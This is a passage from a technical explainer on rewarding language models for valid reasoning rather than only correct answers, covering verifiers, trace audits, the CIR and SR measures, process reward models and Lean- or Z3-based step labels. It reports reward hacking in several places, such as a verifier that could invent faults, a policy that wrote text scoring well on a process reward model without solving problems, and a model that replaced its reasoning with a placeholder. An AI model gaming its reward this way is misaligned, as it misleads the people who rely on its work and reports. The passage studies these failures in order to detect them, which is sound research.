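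Shao and colleagues instead trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is an expert's. This reward is itself an outcome check and had the same weakness, since the verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its score. As scored by that second model, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

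A model trained to write proofs that satisfied the verifier solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs. The results show that rewarding the quality of a proof can work, but not that it is necessary, because the experiment had no matching model trained on final answers alone.

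### How to audit a sample

Published rates of flawed reasoning behind accepted answers come from other models and problems, so a developer who needs the rate for their own model and problems has to measure it.

1. Write down what counts as a flaw. The rules should cover skipped steps, false remarks that don't affect the answer, and mistakes that the model later corrects.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted outputs, with no more than one per problem, because solutions to the same problem tend to share flaws. Set aside any with wrong answers and count them separately, since those are errors by the answer checker.
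3. Grade blind. Hide the model's name, the stage of training and any score. Mix in some solutions with wrong answers, so that graders can't assume the method worked.
4. Plant some errors in sound solutions to see how many the graders catch. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a set of 48 solutions to USAMO problems made in this way, each with errors matched to deductions in the marking scheme.
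5. Have two people independently grade part of the sample, and let graders abstain when they aren't qualified to judge.
6. Report the count, an interval and the rate of disagreement.

Blind grading is easy to get wrong. Petrov's team removed the models' names in its first round, but it later added the four models that ranked highest, and their solutions weren't fully anonymous.

Suppose graders find 14 flawed traces in a sample of 200. The rate is 7%. A good 95% interval for a small percentage is

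(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.07, n is 200 and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 4% to 11%. A sample of 200 is therefore enough to show that flawed reasoning is neither negligible nor typical, but not to compare two similar models. Detecting a fall from 7% to 3.5% with reasonable confidence takes about 630 solutions from each model.

The interval doesn't account for grading mistakes. Dekoninck's team had two judges grade about 10% of its 5,062 proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If each judge is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.904, so e is about 5%. Errors of this size matter a great deal when few traces are flawed. If graders wrongly flag 5% of sound traces and miss 5% of flawed ones, an observed rate of 7% corresponds to a true rate of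 only about 2%. If they never flag a sound trace but miss a fifth of the flawed ones, the true rate is nearly 9%. Rechecking every flagged trace removes most of the false alarms, and the planted errors can be used to estimate how many flaws the graders miss.

Language models can do some of the grading, but the choice of model matters. In Petrov's study, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 inflated scores by up to 22 times. Another grader, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI models, including its own. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs when it took the majority of five judgments, about as often as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 matched it on 61.4%. Calling every proof incorrect would have done better, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct. A model should not audit its own proofs, because three of the four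 models that did so were less accurate on them than on other models' proofs.

It is safer to have the model point out possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus worked with such notes for most of the project and reported that the notes helped them work faster and catch more errors. Their rate of agreement with the model that wrote the notes didn't change significantly, so the notes don't seem to have biased them.

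### Measuring whether the trace produced the answer

Grading the final answer can't show whether the model used its reasoning trace to reach it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two relevant measures.

*Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) tests how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researcher cuts the trace off after its first k tokens, forces the model to answer, and records the probability p_k of the answer that it originally gave. If the full trace has T tokens, then

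CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2, where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the four divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so CIR is 0.30. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero, because the model had settled on its answer before writing the trace.

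A low CIR doesn't always mean that the trace was useless. If a model works out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking it, most of the divergences are near zero and so is the average, although the first tenth was essential. For this reason, p_k is worth plotting alongside the average.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. After deleting the answer from the trace, the researcher asks a second model to follow the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. Then

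SR = 1 if the two answers are the same, and 0 otherwise

and the researcher averages this over many outputs. Taken literally, the formula also gives 1 when the second model finds no answer either time, so anyone who reuses it should count that case as 0.

Here is how SR would probably turn out for three traces that lead to 1/4.

| Trace, with the answer deleted | Valid? | Answer with the question | Answer without it | SR |
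|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 16/64, divide both numbers by 16." | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| "In 16/64, cross out both sixes." | No | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| "Divide both numbers by their largest common factor." | Yes | 1/4 | None | 0 |

SR rewards a trace for being specific, but neither SR nor CIR measures whether it is valid. For a fraction this simple, CIR might be near zero for all three traces, since most models can produce the answer immediately.

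### What happened when only answers earned a reward

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles and exercises. They chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time. In each run, they used GRPO with 20,000 examples and rewarded only the answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, so outcome rewards don't reliably improve either measure, though they don't usually lower them. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the trace made little difference to the answer.

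In a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids. In the most extreme case, a Llama model solving futoshiki, a number puzzle, had by the end of training replaced its whole trace with "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

To test whether these traces helped, Yu's team repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the low scores are meaningful, because the difference in accuracy with and without a trace doesn't depend on how the team defined either measure.

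CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both also tended to finish high on tasks where they started high, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly built on the model's existing reasoning habits. The chess experiments in an earlier section also suggest this, since the examples a model learned from before reinforcement learning affected its explanations.

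### Two remedies

Yu's team tried to change those habits before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, they trained the model to imitate a few traces from o3-mini, with the final answers left out, and then ran the usual training.

| Traces imitated | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
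| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Part of this gain may come from the method each trace demonstrates rather than from greater reliance on reasoning.

The other remedy needs no expert traces. The team added one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or reward = score for the answer + β × CIR

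CIR was calculated at ten points in each trace to save computation. With α or β set to 1, both CIR and SR rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, which makes it less likely that the model had simply learned to exploit one formula. The obvious way to exploit SR is to repeat the question in the trace, but a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question also improved.

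A developer who copies this should monitor accuracy, because when α is 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace earns the same reward as a correct answer with an insufficient one. The added reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid, so it could favour a clear explanation of an invalid method, such as crossing out the sixes.

### How far these results reach

The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the main results come from the one with 3 billion. Such a model can learn to do many of the tasks without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising that its written reasoning decayed on those tasks. The decline depends on the task. When Yu's team trained the same way on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

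SR also depends on the model that reads the trace. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which may fail to follow a valid trace or may fill in a missing step itself. Replacing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical results, with a correlation of 0.97. But both models come from OpenAI and could share the same weaknesses, so a comparison with human readers would be a better test.

### When outcome rewards favour valid reasoning

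Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Let α now be the probability that a valid trace ends in a correct answer, β the same probability for an invalid trace, and v the share of traces that are valid. The average reward is μ = vα + (1 − v)β, and its standard deviation is σ. In a large group of outputs, GRPO gives these average advantages:

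valid traces: (1 − v)(α − β)/σ

invalid traces: −v(α − β)/σ

Valid reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α, and invalid reasoning does so with probability β. If α is greater than β, the average normalised advantage is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones, so training favours valid reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and the share of valid traces, v, is 0.2, valid traces get +0.97 on average and invalid ones −0.24.

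GRPO still reinforces solution B as strongly as solution A, giving each an advantage of about +1.18 in this example. Invalid traces score poorly on average because most of them end in wrong answers.

The average can hide a successful shortcut, though. A method's advantage is its success rate minus the model's average success rate, μ, all divided by σ. In the example μ is 0.42, so an invalid shortcut that works 60% of the time has an advantage of +0.36 and becomes more common. It starts to become less common once the model's average success rate rises above 60%, but this never happens to a shortcut that always works on the training problems. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce invalid reasoning when it happens to give the right answers.

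Wen's team tested the idea on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. With enough attempts per problem, the original model reached the correct final answer at least once on as many problems as the trained model. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that the training added no new ability. Wen's team then counted an attempt only if its reasoning was valid as well. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and absent on another that included a lot of physics.

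In the researchers' own training run, the share of correct answers with valid reasoning traces rose from the first steps onward, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all of the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of the traces were still flawed.

The main weakness of this evidence is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which makes the size of the result less trustworthy than its direction. What appears to be the same model agreed with human judges on only 70.7% of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, where calling every proof incorrect would have produced 64% agreement. Taking a majority of five judgments raised agreement to just 71.3%, so asking the judge several times, as Wen's team did, may not remove its errors. However, checking AIME solutions is probably easier than checking olympiad proofs, and Wen's team confirmed some of the hardest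 cases by hand.

The gap between α and β can reconcile the two studies. On hard mathematics, a model that reasons badly usually gets the wrong answer, so α is much larger than β and training favours valid traces. On a puzzle that the model can solve without writing out any reasoning, a vague or invalid trace leads to the right answer almost as often as a good one. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.88, with v still at 0.2, valid traces get an average advantage of only +0.05, so training does almost nothing to keep the reasoning from getting worse. The rise in CIR and SR on the hardest MATH problems fits this explanation.

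The studies also measured different things. Wen's judge assessed whether a trace was valid, while CIR measures whether the model used it, so training could make traces more valid while the model uses them less. Ruling this out would require measuring both on the same training runs, preferably with tasks ranging from ones where writing out the reasoning helps a great deal to ones where it doesn't help at all.

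Before relying on a model's traces, a developer can run a small version of this test by comparing the model's accuracy on a few hundred problems when it reasons first and when it must answer immediately. If the two accuracies are close, the model doesn't need the trace on those problems, and even a flawless trace is weak evidence of how it reached the answer. If reasoning helps a lot, the developer can cut the traces off at each tenth of their length to see where the answer becomes likely, and graders can concentrate on the steps just before that point.

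## Deciding whether to check the steps as well

An audit can show how often a model reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning, but people can't audit every output. Checking steps automatically requires either a formal tool or a process reward model, which scores each step. Whether to add a step check to a working outcome check depends mostly on how people will use the output, and partly on how good the available step labels are.

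### Labels from people

Most process reward models learn from solutions in which each step is labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Human labels are usually the most accurate and the most expensive. Lightman's team collected 800,000 step labels for the comparison in which step labels beat outcome labels, all of them for competition mathematics.

People also disagree about which steps are wrong. ProcessBench is a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's developers discarded 30% of the solutions people had marked, because the markers agreed too little.

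One way to save money is to have people check only the steps whose automatic labels are uncertain. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ActPRM that does this. The method doesn't correct wrong labels that the automatic labeller assigns with high confidence.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, worked out how to get step labels from an ordinary answer key. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it n times, and check each final answer. The step's score is

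q = (1/n) × Σ [aᵢ = a*], summed over i from 1 to n

where aᵢ is the answer from continuation i, a* is the reference answer, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if not. A simpler version labels the step "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The team used eight continuations per step.

This method gives full credit to solution B, which turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Once the text contains "cross out the sixes, which leaves 1/4", nearly every continuation will answer 1/4, so q is close to 1. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2, so q is close to 0 unless the model notices the mistake. The paper defines a good step as one that tends to lead to the right answer, so its score is still an outcome check, applied to unfinished solutions.

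The labels also depend on how good the model is at finishing solutions. If it recovers from a particular wrong step 10% of the time, the simpler version, using eight continuations, labels that step "correct" 57% of the time. If a step is valid but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, it labels the step "incorrect" 66% of the time.

Even so, these labels help choose answers. With 256 candidates per problem on MATH-500, the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model beat an outcome reward model by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the solutions.

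Checking steps can take a lot of computation. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems and ran eight continuations from each step. If a solution averages ten steps, that makes at least 240 million continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a system called OmegaPRM that needs less computation because it finds the first wrong step by binary search. A 16-step solution then needs about 4 checks instead of 16, though the search can identify the wrong step if the model recovers from an early mistake. *SCAN* (2025) is a newer attempt to reduce both the computation and the number of wrong labels.

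### Finding errors or choosing answers

Zhang's team trained process reward models on labels from three sources: continuations, a language model judge and humans. The first two sets of labels covered the same solutions, while the human labels came from Lightman's dataset. The team tested the models in two ways. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on those that don't.

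| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Correct answer chosen from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But a developer who compares process reward models only by the answers they choose could easily pick the one that is worst at finding errors. That test counts a solution like B as correct, so detecting what is wrong with it does not improve a model's score.

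Zhang and colleagues also noticed that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer. This suggests that the models had shifted towards judging the final answer instead of each step. A developer can check for the same pattern in a few hundred scored solutions.

The team kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

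### Labels from a logic solver

A formal tool can label a step without people or repeated sampling. Kamoi and colleagues built a system called FoVer, which uses the logic solver Z3 and the theorem prover Isabelle. One of their examples has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The question is whether C follows. A model answers that it does, and gives two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
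2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

To check a step, Z3 searches for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. Step 1 passes because no such case exists. Step 2 fails because A and B could both be true while C is false. The model cited "A implies B" in step 2 when it should have cited "B implies C". The final answer is still correct, since C follows from the three premises, so an answer checker would accept this solution.

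Kamoi's team used Z3 to label 20,000 steps in logic problems and Isabelle to label 20,000 steps in formal proofs about school mathematics. They trained two small models on these labels and tested the models on reasoning in ordinary language.

| Model | Telling correct steps from wrong ones | Choosing from 7, logic | Choosing from 7, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% → 77.3% | 48.9% → 50.6% | 53.0% → 54.7% |
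| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.9% → 85.8% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 64.8% → 66.2% |

The first measure is the chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. It rose by about 10 points, while accuracy at choosing answers rose by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. The scales aren't directly comparable, but some gap is expected because better scoring changes nothing on problems where all seven candidates are right or all seven are wrong. FoVer's labels are therefore more useful for finding errors than for getting better answers.

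Training on strict labels can also make a model too strict. In one example, the task was to find a whole number x with 4.2 < x < 5.444…, and the solver wrote the upper limit as 5.44. The rounding was harmless, but FoVer training lowered the Llama model's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Labels for proofs in ordinary language

FoVer's training solutions are already formal, so the tools can label them exactly. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, label proofs written in ordinary language. Claude writes a proof in one attempt and pairs each sentence with a step in Lean. Claude gets no feedback from Lean, because it would use that feedback to correct the mistakes the team wants to label. Lean checks the steps in order. Those before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and everything after it get "incorrect". In a second call, a language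 model decides whether the mathematics failed or only the Lean code, and it may repair the code once.

This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human labelling. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the ordinary-language text alone. It labelled every step correctly for 74.7% of 200 proofs held out from training, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on Lightman's human labels and 48.2% before training. It also did better than the human-label version on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, ProcessBench, the human-label version scored higher, 83.0 to 74.9, probably because ProcessBench's short solutions resemble the ones Lightman's labellers marked.

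The team didn't have a language model label the same proofs for comparison, so some of the advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean. The gain in choosing between proofs was again small. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the model picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice.

The "incorrect" labels are much less reliable than the "correct" ones. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed 99 proofs without seeing the labels, it disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct and found nothing wrong with 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues traced much of this to faulty Lean code for sound mathematics, and removed the types of failure most often responsible. In the two largest remaining types, Claude still judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. Claude may have missed some real errors, but a step's failure in Lean is weak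 evidence that the step is wrong.

### Step scores in reinforcement learning

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training. Its method uses a process reward model only for those groups. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer checker alone determines the reward.

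When every answer is wrong, the credit for step j is the sum of the scores for that step and all later ones:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

where S is the number of steps. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. GRPO's usual normalization then turns the credits into advantages. A developer who copies this should watch the length of the outputs. If scores lie between 0 and 1, ten steps that score 0.5 start with a credit of 5, which beats four perfect steps.

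The paper's method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% with ordinary GRPO to 27.8% for the small model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. Much of the 20% comes from one benchmark, on which the small model's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. A modified GRPO without any step scores averaged 26.6% with the small model, so the step scores may have added only about one percentage point.

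When the process reward model replaced the answer checker and the reward was the product of the step scores, the small model's accuracy on GSM8K ended at 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. The policy had learned to write text that scored well without solving the problems. In a comparison where fewer than 2% of answers were correct, its outputs averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training and 0.03 on a different one. For *VeriGate* the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Scoring a sample of outputs with a second process reward model that was not used in training can detect this kind of exploitation with little extra computation.

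*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to reward separate parts of the reasoning. Each problem asks whether some premises make a claim true, false or unknown. The model writes a case for each of the three answers, and the cases for true and false include a Lean proof. Each case earns its own reward, which affects only the text of that case, and a further reward for the final answer affects the whole response. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.8 to 6.4 points higher than with the best alternative, depending on the model.

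The paper's breakdown for Qwen3-8B shows where the improvement came from.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, trained with answer rewards | 92.7% |
| Translated, trained with answer rewards and a reward for each case | 93.7% |
| The same, with repair of failed proofs during use | 96.5% |

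Most of the gain came from translation. The separate rewards added one point over answer rewards, which could be chance on a test of 1,700 problems. When the team applied the reward for each case to the whole response, accuracy fell to 90.8%, lower than with training on answers alone. Repair, which sends Lean's error messages back to the model, added more than the separate rewards did, raising the share of proofs that passed from 42.3% to 76.4%. A developer with access to a formal tool might therefore try using it to give the model feedback during problem solving before building a reward from it.

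### The argument that outcomes are enough

These modest gains fit a theoretical argument that outcomes contain most of the information a learner needs. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a setting in which each step has a hidden reward and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. The learner has a fixed set of recorded solutions with only their total rewards, and finds the step rewards whose sums best fit those totals.

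Suppose a solution has two steps, first x or y and then u or v, with these totals: xu 0.9, yu 0.5, xv 0.6, yv 0.2. Nobody has scored a single step, but x is plainly worth 0.4 more than y, whichever step follows. The theorem extends this idea to longer solutions. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

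H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded solutions, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a particular situation and take a particular step there. Learning from step rewards also requires data in proportion to C, so learning from outcomes is statistically no harder, up to polynomial factors in H. Those factors can be large in practice. If solutions become ten times as long, keeping this bound the same requires a thousand times as many recorded solutions.

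Jia and colleagues conclude that where step supervision does better in experiments, the cause is probably the training algorithm rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This is a good reason to try improving outcome-based training before paying for step labels. The conclusion doesn't extend to validity, though, because the theorem only lets a learner recover the per-step quantities that add up to the outcome, and an answer checker gives 1 to both A and B. To recover which steps are valid, the learner would need an outcome such as the number of valid steps, which answer checkers don't measure.

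The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for language models. In the example, u is the same step in the same situation whether it follows x or y. When a model writes text, the situation includes everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then depends on coverage of whole solutions, and that this coverage can be exponentially worse.

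Their theorem covers only data collected in advance. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), proves a similar result for a learner that gathers its own data, under a related coverage condition. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of unknown quantities in the reward. With feedback on each step, the number of attempts grows only as d². Step feedback can therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in some problems, though nobody has shown that ordinary reasoning tasks are among them.

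Another theorem by Jia and colleagues is relevant to labels from sampled continuations. Rewarding a step by the chance of success after it can lead to a worse policy, even if the estimates are perfect. Rewarding it by the change in that chance avoids this problem. If a step lowers the chance of success from 95% to 85%, the first method gives this harmful step a reward of 0.85, and the second gives it −0.10. Neither method would penalize the invalid step of crossing out the sixes in 16/64, because it can only raise the chance of answering 1/4.

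### Steps that no tool can check

Formal tools can check only steps that can be stated formally. Lean can't determine whether a witness is credible or whether a physical approximation is reasonable. *VeriLogic* has no proof to check when the answer is "unknown", because failing to prove a claim doesn't show that it can't be proved. In some fields a program can check part of the reasoning, as with the questions about bias in clinical trials or the claims about chess positions in earlier sections, but a person or a language model still has to check the rest.

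Small error rates also add up over a long trace. If a step checker wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 45% of valid 30-step traces. A developer who rejects every trace with a flagged step would lose nearly half of these valid traces.

### Choosing by how people will use the output

Before buying labels or training anything, a developer should have people grade the reasoning in about 200 outputs that passed the outcome check. If flaws are rare enough to be acceptable for the application, the outcome check is enough for now. Otherwise, what to do next depends on how the model will be used.

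1. Only the answer matters, and someone can recheck it. A timetable is an example, since a program can confirm that it has no clashes however the model produced it. Use the outcome check alone and spend the money on reducing its false positives. Step scores are worth trying only if training stalls because every attempt fails, and the outcome check should still decide whenever it can tell attempts apart.
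2. People will reuse the method on new cases. Test it on more cases first, chosen to differ from the ones it has already passed. Crossing out digits gets 16/64 right but preserves the value of only 4 of the 360 fractions of that form, so a handful of extra fractions would expose it without anyone reading a step. Add step checks if new cases with known answers are scarce, or if a rare failure would be too costly to discover in use.
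3. People will rely on the explanation, for example to teach a pupil or justify a medical decision. Check the steps, because no number of correct answers makes an invalid explanation safe to repeat. Use a formal tool where the steps allow it. Elsewhere, use a process reward model that has done well at finding errors, and have people review what it flags.

In the last case, the developer can estimate how much the step check will achieve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted outputs have flawed reasoning, and the checker flags 80% of those and 15% of the sound ones. It sends 215 outputs to people for review, of which 135 are sound, and passes 785, of which 20 are flawed. The share of flawed explanations among outputs that skip review falls from 10% to about 2.5%. If that is too much reviewing, the developer can flag fewer outputs and accept more flawed explanations, or show users the answer without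 the explanation.

Some readers will also want to know how the model actually reached its decision, for instance when someone is appealing against it. Checking that every step is valid doesn't establish this, so the developer would also need to cut the trace short and measure how the answer changes, as in the previous section.
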